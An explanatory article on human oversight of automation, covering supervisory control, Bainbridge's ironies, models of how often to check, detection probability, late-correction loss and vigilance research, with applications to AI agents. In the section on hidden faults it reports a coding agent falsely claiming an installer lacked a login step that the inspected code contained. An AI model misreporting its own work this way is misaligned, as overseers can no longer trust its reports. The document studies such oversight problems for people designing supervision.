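# Human oversight of automation: how often to check, and what late correction costs

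## Supervising a machine: the interval between a fault and its correction

In human oversight of automation, a machine does a job and a person remains responsible for catching its mistakes. Airliner cockpits, refineries and power stations have worked this way for decades. More recently, the arrangement has spread to office work, where AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) write code and answer mail. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so some time passes between a machine's mistake and its correction, and harm can build up during that interval. Researchers in aviation, process control and nuclear power have studied the interval since the 1950s to learn how often the person should check and how much harm a late correction allows.

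### Supervisory control

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, gave the idea much of its present form. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the name to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager sees the results mostly in summary. A machine's supervisor has the same relationship with a computer that reads the sensors and moves the controls.

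On a long flight, the pilot sets a heading, an altitude and a speed, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold them. The pilot still has to notice if the aircraft strays from the plan. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), treats this monitoring as part of flying and covers it alongside manual flying and the management of automated systems.

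A chemical plant operator sets target temperatures, pressures and flows, and automatic controllers open and close valves to reach them. A large plant has far more controllers than one person can watch, so the operator depends on alarms to find the part that needs attention.

In a nuclear control room, the split of work between the crew and automatic systems depends on how severe the failure is. Sheridan and Hennessy describe electronic safeguards that respond to extreme abnormalities by inserting boron rods to stop the chain reaction and injecting high-pressure coolant. The crew takes the follow-up actions and manages less threatening failures alone, so people handle many of the slower and more ambiguous faults.

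Sheridan split the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (The 1984 report uses "instruct" where later accounts use "teach".) The supervisor plans what the computer should control and when to shut it down, then teaches the computer by entering that plan. While monitoring, the supervisor watches normal operation and makes small adjustments to the targets. The supervisor intervenes by breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand, and learns from the experience how to improve the next plan. These functions repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a short loop, an intervention and the new instructions after it take longer, and lessons reach the planning stage only at long intervals. A fault missed during monitoring may therefore go unnoticed for a long time, until the supervisor finds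 it in one of the slower loops.

### Levels of automation

How much the supervisor has left to do depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the low end, a pilot flies by hand, reading the instruments, choosing the course and moving the controls. At the high end, the reactor safeguards act without human approval.

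Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, present a later ten-level scale that is more explicit about who does what. It divides control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each to the person, the computer or both. At the ninth level, "supervisory control", the computer shares the monitoring with the person and does everything else. Sheridan's broader use of the term covers all three cases above.

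Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so each step up a scale of this sort does more than remove human work. A pilot who stops steering starts watching, which is a different job with its own ways of going wrong.

### From fault to effect

In an invented example, a cooling-water valve at the chemical plant sticks half shut at 2:00 a.m. (onset). The automatic controller compensates by opening a second valve, and the temperature holds. By 2:12 the second valve is wide open and the temperature begins to climb (first visible sign). The operator, who checks the temperature screen every 20 minutes, sees the climb at 2:20 (detection). By 2:28 the operator has ruled out a bad sensor and traced the trouble to the stuck valve (diagnosis). At 2:30 the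 operator chooses to cut the feed rather than shut the reactor down (decision), and makes the change at 2:32 (action). Because a large vessel responds slowly, the temperature doesn't start to fall until 2:40 (effect).

Of those 40 minutes, the fault was invisible for 12 and then visible but unseen for 8. Thinking and acting took another 12, and the last 8 were physical lag. An operator who never looked away from the screen would have saved only 8 minutes. So the checking interval, the time between one human check and the next, determines only part of the delay, though it can become the largest part. The delay also depends on the detection probability, the chance that a single check reveals a fault that is present. If the operator had looked at the screen at 2:20 and missed the climb, the next check would have been at 2:40, adding 20 minutes to the delay.

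The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem behind the example's 12 hidden minutes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would reveal it, until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that the automatic system also monitor for unusual movements, so that it fails obviously.

AI agents also have hidden faults. *When Should a Human Take Back Control* (2026) examines a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The read failed, so the fault was visible as soon as it occurred. Later the agent reported that a software installer lacked a login step, even though the code it had inspected contained that step. A false report like that may not trigger an error message. A supervisor may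 discover it by checking the claim against the code, or only much later, when something built on it breaks.

### Three shapes of loss

Late-correction loss is the harm or cost that builds up between the start of a fault and the moment a correction takes effect. The name is a working label, not an established term. If h(t) is the rate of harm t minutes after onset, and T is the length of the interval, the loss is the integral of h(t) from 0 to T. How much an extra minute adds to the loss depends on how h changes over time.

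Suppose a fault spoils product at a steady $100 a minute. If an operator corrects it after T minutes, the loss is 100 × T dollars. If the rate of harm instead doubles every five minutes, as it might when heat speeds up a reaction that gives off more heat, the loss could be 100 × (2^(T/5) − 1) dollars. In a third case, nothing is lost until minute 15, when a relief valve vents the batch into the air at a cost of $10,000, and no later action can recover it.

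| Correction takes effect after | Steady harm | Exponential harm | Irreversible step at minute 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $1,000 | $300 | $0 |
| 20 minutes | $2,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| 40 minutes | $4,000 | $25,500 | $10,000 |

With steady harm, every minute saved prevents the same amount of harm. Exponential harm totals less than steady harm for the first 20 minutes but more than six times as much at 40, with half of that total arriving in the last five minutes. With the irreversible step, cutting the delay from 40 minutes to 20 prevents no harm, while cutting it from 16 to 14 prevents all of it.

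Average delay is therefore a poor guide to loss unless harm accumulates at a steady rate. Two faults that last 20 minutes each have the same average delay as one that lasts 10 minutes and one that lasts 30, and with steady harm each pair costs $4,000. If harm grows exponentially, the even pair costs $3,000 and the uneven pair $6,600, because the longer delay adds more than the shorter one saves. If the harm occurs all at once at a deadline, the even pair costs $20,000 and the uneven pair $10,000, because the 10-minute fault is corrected in time. Any formula engineers use to set the checking interval needs some assumption about how harm grows with delay.

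Real faults mix these shapes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways in which an AI agent's errors develop. In contamination, the agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it, and in a cascade, one error influences several later events. Neither has to grow exponentially, but in both, the tenth minute of a fault can do more harm than the first. The list also includes external impact, where consequences outside the system remain after it is restored. A sent email is an everyday example, and it follows the same pattern as the relief valve.

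### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can check before the machine acts, while it acts or after it has finished. Approval beforehand is the surest protection against an irreversible step. With AI agents, it usually takes the form of a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a particular action before the agent takes it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a checkpoint that appears after a payment, a delivered message or a changed record "records consent too late". It recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated the task. Asking about everything else interrupts long tasks and can turn the work into a stream of prompts.

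Approving a machine's actions also involves a person less than it seems to. Kaber and Endsley describe a "passive information processor", who must understand another controller's actions and accept or reject them. They think people perform this role badly for much the same reason that people monitor badly, which is that they are not doing the work themselves.

Monitoring during the run suits harm that builds up gradually, where catching it earlier always prevents some of the damage, but the supervisor must be able to keep pace. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews each action as it happens, she loses most of the benefit of delegating, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may not see a harm until it is complete. They conclude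 that much of the supervisor's work should move to planning and teaching before the run and learning after it. During the run, she is called in when conditions fixed in advance are met.

Review afterwards can repair what is reversible and improve the next plan, but it is weak as the only safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents during execution, because inspecting outputs does not reliably catch errors and testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. This conflicts only partly with Baum and colleagues, who keep human intervention for the situations their conditions describe. It is unclear whether anyone can write such conditions for faults that nobody has foreseen. Written operating procedures in chemical plants cannot cover every possibility either, and Bainbridge found it ironic that operators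 were trained to follow instructions and then relied on to supply the intelligence.

### The out-of-the-loop problem and Bainbridge's ironies

Each of these arrangements depends on a person who can take over when needed. But people who take over from automation they had only been watching may notice less, understand less or have less control, which is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley list four parts of it: people fail to observe changes in the system, they trust the computer too much, they lose situation awareness, and their manual skill decays. Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what the system will do next.

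These failings lengthen different stages of the interval. Inattention and excess trust delay detection, poor situation awareness slows diagnosis and decision, and lack of practice impairs the corrective action. Excess trust, also known as automation complacency, means checking a usually reliable machine less often than its actual failure rate warrants. Rare checks may therefore be sensible for a machine that rarely fails.

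Bainbridge explained in 1983 why good engineering tends to produce this problem. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. During these rare takeovers, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but months of watching provide neither.

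Practiced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice may set it swinging, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the swings. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

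Operators who monitor an automated plant cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because it was installed to make decisions faster and on more information than a person could. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Some operators evidently disliked this role. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

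She suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Frequent alarms would keep operators in practice, but a good plant has few, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

Automation can still be worthwhile despite these problems. If a better controller cuts faults from ten a year to one, and the operator's lost practice makes that one three times as damaging, the yearly damage still falls by 70 percent. It rises only if the remaining fault does more damage than ten of the old ones, as it might if it ends in an irreversible step. Bainbridge's paper relies on what psychologists knew about skill and memory and contains little data of its own, but experimenters have since tested parts of its argument.

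Bainbridge argued that whether a human can correct a failure depends on how fast it happens. Operators can shut a process down manually if it can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, they can buy time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. When a failure happens within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

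## Mathematical models of how often to check

Even when a process leaves operators several minutes to step in, someone has to decide how often they check it. The earliest mathematical models of this came from aviation, where one pilot has to watch many instruments.

### Reading a panel of instruments

In the 1950s, the engineering psychologist John Senders began modeling how often people must check a dial, starting from the sampling theorem in communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second (its bandwidth), readings spaced 1/(2W) seconds apart are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. An observer who wants to track all of a dial's movement must therefore look at it at least 2W times a second. That means looking every five seconds at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second, and every two and a half seconds at one with twice that bandwidth.

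Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, also work out how long each look should last. The observer takes in log2(A/E) bits of information per look, where A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E is the reading error the task allows. If reading time increases linearly with information, a look lasts K × log2(A/E) + m seconds, where K is the time per bit and m covers the eye movement and a minimum pause. Multiplying this by 2W, the number of looks per second, gives the share of the observer's time the dial takes up. When the shares for all the dials on a panel add up to more than 1, the panel needs more attention than one person can give.

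In a test of the theory, five high school students watched six dials and pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer passed 40 on a scale from −50 to 50. The dials' bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 and added up to 1.20, so the rule required 2.4 looks a second. In earlier studies, a look had taken about 0.4 seconds on average, including the eye movement, so the students were working close to their limit of about 2.5 looks a second.

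Two looks in a row at the same dial appear in an eye-movement record as one long look, so the recorded counts can't be compared directly with the theory. Under the theory, the fastest dial should get 16 times as many looks as the slowest. But if the observer chooses each dial at random in proportion to its bandwidth, 40 percent of the looks at the fastest dial will follow another look at it, and the recorded ratio will fall to about 10. The team concluded that the results as a whole strongly supported the simple theory of how often and how long people look.

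That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory describes someone reconstructing a signal, while the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. Senders and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They explain that in the original 1954 experiment, how often people looked at a dial followed its signal's bandwidth because all the signals had the same power and the same limits. If either had differed between dials, the proportions would not have held. Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, call the match "somewhat fortuitous" for this reason.

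Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, reports that the result is easy to repeat with people who have practised for several hours, but that beginners may check the dials in clockwise order. Another researcher failed to find the pattern in a similar task and suggested that it appears only when observers are near their limit. People with effort to spare invent conscious strategies, which tend to be worse.

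An observer who is only checking whether a signal is over a limit should use the last reading to decide when to look again. Jerome Elkind, one of Senders's co-authors, worked out how. Suppose the signal varies around zero with standard deviation σ, and ρ(t) is the correlation between its value now and its value t minutes later. After a reading of Y, the best forecast for time t is ρ(t) × Y, and the variance around that forecast is σ²(1 − ρ(t)²). As t increases, the forecast drifts back towards zero and becomes less certain. The observer should look again when the probability that the signal is over the limit reaches the highest risk they will accept.

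If a signal's correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of ten minutes, the limit is 2σ, and the accepted risk is 1 percent, an observer who reads zero can wait 6.7 minutes before checking again. After a reading halfway to the limit, the observer can wait only 1.3 minutes, and after a reading at the limit, no time. A fixed interval would therefore be too short after a reading of zero or too long after one halfway to the limit. According to Baron and Kleinman, nobody had tested this version against data by 1968, though a related model by Richard Smallwood, in which the observer checks the dial most likely to be over its limit, had given encouraging results on the simple laboratory task.

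Jaime Carbonell's 1966 model added a measure of how much each limit matters. It treats the instruments as a queue for the pilot's attention and assigns a cost to crossing each instrument's limit. The pilot looks at the instrument for which the probability of a crossing times its cost is highest. If the altimeter has a 1 percent chance of being out of limits and a crossing would cost 1,000, the product is 10. A fuel gauge with a 5 percent chance and a cost of 100 scores 5, so the pilot checks the altimeter first even though it is less likely to be out of limits. Once the pilot has seen that the altitude is well within limits, the altimeter's probability drops to near zero and the fuel gauge comes next.

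Carbonell's rule requires a probability and a cost for every instrument, which few pilots could supply. Its simple form also ignores what one instrument reveals about another. Baron and Kleinman made the same criticism of the models from Senders's group and Smallwood. They added that these models treated the person purely as a monitor, although a pilot's control actions affect what the pilot next needs to see.

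For a supervisor of automation, the most serious omission is the time a check takes. In Carbonell's model, the only drawback of looking at one instrument is neglecting the others, so a pilot with a single instrument would never look away. Moray and a colleague recorded where radar operators looked, second by second, and found that they seldom looked at one crowded information board. When they did, they had a 69 percent chance of still looking at it a second later. While reading it, they could not watch the radar.

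### The value and price of a check

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, assigns a penalty to each check and asks how long the supervisor should wait before checking again. The supervisor sets a control to suit a process whose state keeps changing, and resets it after every check using the best information available. The value of each moment, V(x, u), depends on the state x and the control setting u.

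A supervisor who never checks knows only how often each state tends to occur, so the best plan is to choose the setting with the highest average value and leave it there. For example, a heating engineer who could never read a thermometer would set the boiler for typical weather.

Now suppose that the supervisor watches continuously, at no cost. The supervisor can then match the setting to every state as it arises, so the average value is the highest the process allows. The difference between this value and the value of never checking is the most that any amount of information could be worth per hour. If checking would cost more than that per hour, the supervisor should never check and should leave the setting alone.

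Checking every T hours falls between these extremes. The supervisor knows the state right after a check, but as the reading ages, the range of possible states widens and the best available setting becomes a compromise among them. Sheridan's method calculates the expected value at each age of the reading, averages it from age 0 to age T, and subtracts S/T, the hourly loss from checking. The best T maximizes the result. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis because it calculates how useful an observation will be before anyone makes it.

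A simple case makes the trade-off visible. Suppose the right setting drifts at random, so that t hours after a check the variance of the error is kt. Errors cost C per squared unit per hour. Over an interval of length T, the variance rises steadily from 0 to kT, so it averages kT/2. The total cost per hour is then

S/T + CkT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

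T* = √(2S/(Ck)).

With S = 1, C = 1 and k = 0.5, the best interval between checks is 2 hours. Checks and errors then each cost 0.50 an hour, for a total of 1.00. Checking every hour raises the cost of checks to 1.00 and lowers the cost of errors to 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Checking every four hours swaps those two costs, so the total is also 1.25.

Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than costs do. If a check costs four times as much, the supervisor should check half as often. The cost curve is also flat near its minimum. An interval 20 percent too long adds less than 2 percent to the cost, so a rough estimate of k is usually enough. But an interval wrong by a factor of four more than doubles the cost.

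In this example checking is always worthwhile eventually, because an unchecked error keeps growing. Many processes, however, tend to return to an average. Suppose the right setting has a long-run variance of 1 and its correlation with an earlier value decays with a time constant of four hours. The error variance at first grows at the same 0.5 an hour, then levels off at 1 as the last reading becomes useless. Never checking gives a loss of 1.00 an hour. With S = 1, the best interval lengthens from 2 hours to about 3.4, and the total loss falls to 0.81 an hour. If S is 2 or more, no interval beats leaving the process alone.

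When a supervisor watches several processes, checking one can delay checking another. Moray extends Sheridan's rule by counting against each check the probability that something else will need attention at the same moment. This makes every check on a crowded panel harder to justify, even if it costs no money. The extended rule also requires the supervisor to calculate a lot, and Moray was surprised that people in laboratory experiments came even fairly close to the best schedule.

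### People who pay for samples

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested how people handle the trade-off. Their participants predicted a smooth random signal produced by filtering noise. They worked at their own pace, deciding when to sample next and where to set the control in the meantime. Their score combined a penalty for sampling, per unit of time, with the average squared difference between signal and setting, as in the example above.

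People departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose a long interval even when the best strategy called for it, so they took more samples than they needed.

Sheridan and Rouse interpreted some of the results by looking for the signal that would have made each person's choices nearly optimal. A participant who checked too often for the real signal might have been checking at about the right rate for one that varied more. On this interpretation, people chose reasonably well given what they assumed about the signal, but their assumptions were wrong.

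Moray attributes the shortfall to people predicting with less information than they could have used. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who notices only the level of a smooth signal and not its direction will forecast badly, and their error will grow faster. If k doubles from 0.5 to 1 in the simple case, the best interval drops from 2 hours to 1.4, so frequent checking may be a reasonable response to poor forecasting.

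Moray's review of research on people as intuitive statisticians also describes a more general tendency to demand too much information before deciding and then not make full use of it. In *Costly information sampling* (2019), participants in a pointing task paid for information that could improve their chance of a reward. They adjusted correctly when the costs changed, but almost all of them still bought more information than was optimal. This tendency may persist partly because the cost curve is flat. In the simple case, checking every hour and a half instead of every two hours raises the cost by only 4 percent.

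The two experiments don't show that supervisors of automation check too much. In both, people got useful information from each sample about a quantity they were actively trying to match. But someone watching a reliable machine for a fault usually finds nothing.

### Faults that strike at random

One mathematical model of how often to check comes from factory inspection. An inspector measures a few items from a production line at regular intervals, plots their average on a control chart, and looks for a cause when a point falls outside the limits. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan worked out how to design such a chart to minimize the combined cost of inspection and bad production.

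In a simplified version of Duncan's model, faults start at random at a rate of λ an hour, and each one causes losses of M an hour until someone finds it. Checks happen every h hours, and each one costs b and detects an existing fault with probability P.

A fault that starts at a random moment waits, on average, about h/2 for the next check. If every check has the same chance P of finding it, regardless of earlier misses, the inspector needs 1/P checks on average. The first comes after h/2, and the remaining 1/P − 1 each add a full interval. The average time to detection is therefore

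h/2 + h(1/P − 1) = h(1/P − 1/2).

As long as faults are rare enough that the process is usually healthy, losses come to about λMh(1/P − 1/2) an hour, while checks cost b/h. The total has the same form as in the drifting case, with one term falling as the interval grows and the other rising. Its lowest point is at

h = √(b / (λM(1/P − 1/2))).

Suppose a check costs 2, a fault occurs every 20 hours on average, and each fault causes losses of 100 an hour. If checks find 90 percent of faults, the best interval is about 49 minutes. If they find only 14 percent, it is about 15 minutes.

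More frequent checks only partly make up for poor ones. At P = 0.9, the average fault lasts 30 minutes before detection, and checks and losses together cost about 5 an hour. At P = 0.14, even with a check every 15 minutes, the average fault lasts 98 minutes and the total is about 16 an hour. Keeping the 49-minute schedule would be worse, because the average fault would last more than five hours. The plant could therefore spend up to about 11 an hour on a better display or alarm that raised P from 0.14 to 0.9. P has to come from experiments on how well people notice failures.

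Duncan's full model includes false alarms, which raise the average cost of a check. If 5 percent of checks trigger a needless search costing 40, the average rises from 2 to 4, and the best interval at P = 0.9 lengthens from 49 minutes to 69. A more sensitive alarm limit raises both P and the false-alarm rate, and each increase lengthens the best interval.

A fault keeps causing losses after it is detected, until the correction takes effect. In the example of the stuck cooling valve, that took 20 minutes. If every fault in Duncan's model takes a further D hours to correct, the average loss per hour grows by λMD. This increase doesn't depend on h, so the best interval between checks stays the same. A 20-minute response adds 1.67 an hour to the losses, however often the manager checks. Checking twice as often to compensate would add another 1.24 an hour.

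The same holds for the time a fault stays hidden, as the stuck valve did at first. The remedies are faster diagnosis, faster equipment and instruments that reveal the fault sooner.

Regular intervals suit Duncan's model because the fault rate never changes. A clean check doesn't help predict when the next fault will occur, so there is no reason to hurry or postpone the next check. When readings can give warning of a fault, a flexible schedule can work better. *Variable sampling interval control strategies for a process control problem* considers a process whose average drifts at random and whose measurements contain errors. A statistical filter combines successive measurements into an estimate of the current average, and the strategy uses this estimate to decide both when to adjust the process and when to measure again. As in Elkind's scheme, basing the interval on the data can make control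 more efficient.

### When misses repeat

The term 1/P assumes that each check has the same, independent chance of finding the fault. But a person who has misread a display once may misread it again for the same reason, and repeated checks of a display will never find a fault that it doesn't show.

Suppose 90 percent of faults are obvious at the first check and the other 10 percent are invisible to that kind of check. An engineer who counted first-check detections would record P = 0.9 and expect the average fault to last 30 minutes on the 49-minute schedule. If the invisible faults last eight hours, until a different inspection finds them, the true average is about 70 minutes. Halving the checking interval would reduce that average by only 11 minutes.

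In this situation, a second check that works differently is worth more than several repetitions of the first. An operator can compare a suspicious temperature with the flow and pressure, or send someone to look at the valve. Likewise, rereading the coding agent's report about a login step any number of times would not have shown that it was false. Researchers have since developed a checkpoint model for AI agents, in which it matters just as much whether successive checks share a blind spot.

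### When frequent checks become worse checks

Duncan's formula also treats P as fixed, which assumes that a plant can double the number of checks without changing the quality of each one. That is plausible for an instrument, but a person who has to check twice as often may spend half as long on each check, or pay less attention because so few checks reveal a problem.

Moray gives reasons to expect this. An observer gathers evidence while looking at a display, but if another display needs attention, the observer has to decide using the evidence gathered so far. Moray cites an experiment by Kamil Tulga in which people served several queues of tasks. When the load became too great, their performance fell, and so did their ratings of how hard they were working. Moray concluded that they had lowered their standard of accuracy to keep up. Similarly, air traffic controllers monitored fewer details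 of each aircraft as the number of aircraft rose. In these cases the extra load came from several tasks at once, so they only indirectly support the assumption about repeated checks of a single process.

Rarity could have a similar effect. In the example above, an operator checking every 49 minutes would have a new fault to find at about 1 check in 25, and one checking every 15 minutes at about 1 in 80. Moray warns that people may come to treat very rare events as if they never happened, and may stop checking a source if looking at it never turns up anything useful. Learning theory predicts the same for any action that is never reinforced. He suggests training people specifically to keep checking for rare events, and having the computer record which displays the operator has called up and prompt the operator to check the neglected ones.

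How much this matters depends on how steeply P falls. The delay is h/P − h/2, so shortening the interval helps only as long as it reduces that value. The table below uses the same costs as before and starts from a detection probability of 0.9 at an interval of 48 minutes. In the middle column, P falls with the square root of the interval, so halving the interval cuts P by 29 percent. In the last column, halving the interval halves P. Each entry gives the average time to detection, followed by the total hourly cost of checks and losses.

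| Checking interval | P stays at 0.9 | P falls with the square root | P falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 29 min; 4.9 | 29 min; 4.9 | 29 min; 4.9 |
| 24 minutes | 15 min; 6.2 | 26 min; 7.1 | 41 min; 8.4 |
| 12 minutes | 7 min; 10.6 | 21 min; 11.7 | 47 min; 13.9 |

If P is constant, checking four times as often cuts the delay to a quarter. If P falls with the square root of the interval between checks, the delay shrinks by less than a third. If P falls in proportion to the interval, the delay grows from 29 minutes to 47, and the plant pays four times as much for its checks. The delay grows because a fault then takes roughly the same total checking time to detect however the operator divides up that time, and short intervals lose the advantage of a good first check.

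The formula can mislead an engineer who doesn't know that the detection probability, P, depends on the schedule. Suppose a plant already checks every 24 minutes, and the engineer measures P as 0.45. If the engineer treats P as fixed, the formula recommends checking every 29 minutes, at a true cost of about 7.4 an hour. If P is in fact proportional to the interval between checks, checking every 48 minutes would cost 4.9 an hour, because P would be twice as high as at 24 minutes. The engineer would have to measure P on at least two schedules to discover this.

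These curves are illustrations, and the true relation between frequency and quality could well differ between jobs. Over some range, quality could even rise with frequency, because an operator who checks more often has a fresher memory of what normal looks like. Bainbridge's argument that people best recall the knowledge they use frequently gives this some support.

### When harm cannot be undone

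Finally, Duncan's formula assumes steady harm. With an irreversible step, what matters is the chance of finding the fault in time.

Suppose a fault causes permanent damage 60 minutes after it starts and takes 20 minutes to correct, so the operator has to find it within 40 minutes. On the 49-minute schedule, about 82 percent of faults get a check within that window, and each check detects a fault 90 percent of the time. The operator catches 74 percent of faults in time, and the other 26 percent do permanent damage, even though the schedule is optimal according to the formula. Checking every 20 minutes puts two checks within the window, which catch 99 percent of faults if misses are independent.

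The response time now also affects the schedule. If correction takes 40 minutes instead of 20, the operator has only 20 minutes to find the fault. A 20-minute interval then allows one check, and the success rate drops from 99 to 90 percent. To fit two checks in that time, the operator would have to check every 10 minutes.

Poor detection is much harder to overcome by checking more often. With P = 0.14, the formula's 15-minute schedule fits two or three checks into the 40-minute window and catches about a third of the faults in time. Catching 99 percent would take about 31 independent checks, or one every 78 seconds, and nobody could expect a person checking that often to keep P at 0.14.

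## Experiments on noticing that automation has failed

Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people notice failures by giving them something to watch, introducing faults, and recording which ones they notice and how quickly. In most of these experiments, a fault disappears within seconds if nobody responds. The score is the share of faults people catch in time, which depends on both how often they look and how well they take in what they see.

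### Losing alertness over a watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Research Council in 1993, treats his experiments as the first laboratory research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for signals over long periods.

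Shalev describes the main test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and participants had to report each skip.

After the first half-hour, people missed more of the skips, and they did no better for the rest of the session. Shalev calls the drop drastic, while the National Research Council chapter reports a drop of about 10 percent after 30 minutes and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. A 30-minute break restored performance completely. In another version, participants also had to wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the message lowered their performance overall, but they improved sharply once it arrived, so at least part of the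 loss was not due to exhaustion.

Experimenters have since found this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. It can also take the form of slower responses. In the late 1970s, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with ten changes to find in each half-hour. They took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

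People may miss a signal because they can't tell it from the background, or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these two causes by counting false alarms as well as detections. Suppose an observer at first catches 80 percent of faint blips and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of the periods without one. An hour later, the observer catches 60 percent of the blips and gives a false alarm in 8 percent of the periods without one. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the observer can still tell blips from noise about as well as before, but has become more cautious about reporting them.

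According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many experiments show this second pattern. People may learn how rare the signals are and adjust their expectations. The chapter says that perception itself declines only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. A later paper, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021), complicates this account. It compared the first and last parts of a visual task performed by 99 young adults. In the last part, they were more cautious, perceived signals less well and had more lapses, in which they responded as if they had not been looking at all. A stronger signal would help with weak perception but would do little for someone who was not paying attention.

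In some of the older experiments, the quality of each inspection falls as inspections become more frequent, at least when the observer cannot set the pace. Observers usually inspect a stream of similar events, such as flashes of light, for the odd one that differs, called the signal. When the events come faster, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, even if the same proportion of events are signals.

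People who train with frequent signals later detect more signals than people who train with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appear in the later test. Training on a simulator with frequent faults might therefore help operators notice faults in a plant where they are rare.

The effect of having more to watch is less clear. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In several others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout.

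### Steering and watching

Mackworth's participants could only watch, but a pilot flying by hand has to notice faults while controlling the aircraft. Experimenters have studied whether having control makes faults easier or harder to notice.

The first two direct comparisons of controlling a system with watching it gave opposite results. In an experiment by Laurence Young, people looked for sudden changes in how a simple system responded to its controls. Those watching a display of another person's control took two to five times as long to notice a change as those controlling the system themselves. Arye Ephrath had professional pilots land a simulated aircraft and look for deviations introduced into its flight path. They missed fewer deviations, and noticed them sooner, in the direction the autopilot was controlling than in the one they were controlling themselves. Ephrath and Young (1981)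 later brought the two sets of results together in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, explain why either steering or monitoring could make faults easier to notice. People who are steering know what they just told the system to do, so they have a more precise idea of what it should do next. They can also feel their own hand movements change as they adapt to a fault. But steering takes attention, which leaves less for noticing faults.

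The type of fault affects whether the feel of the controls or spare attention matters more. Young changed how the system responded to its controls, which a person steering could readily feel through the stick. Ephrath's faults moved the aircraft off its path, which a person only watching could see on the instruments. His pilots also had two directions to deal with and an extra task that measured their workload, so steering probably left them less attention for spotting faults.

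The two groups of watchers also saw different things. In Young's experiment, the person at the controls adapted to the change, which partly hid it from anyone watching the screen. Ephrath's autopilot did not adapt, so the deviation remained visible. Bainbridge warned that automatic control could hide a failure in the same way as Young's human controllers. People who adapt quickly can even hide a fault from themselves, because the display looks normal and only their hand movements have changed. Wickens and Kessel cite anecdotal reports of people who adapted to a change without noticing it.

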